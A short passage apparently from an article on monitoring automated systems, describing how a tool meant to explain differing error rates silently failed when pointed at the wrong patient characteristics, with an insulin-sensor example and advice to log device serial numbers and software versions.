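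Finding the cause of a change is harder still. Another part of the same system was meant to explain why error rates differed between groups. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when Roy and colleagues gave it the wrong patient characteristics to examine, it recognized none of 48 cases and gave no sign that it had failed. An insulin manufacturer could make the same mistake by examining users' ages when a faulty batch of sensors caused the drift. Recording the sensor's serial number and software version with every reading would at least make the right comparison possible.
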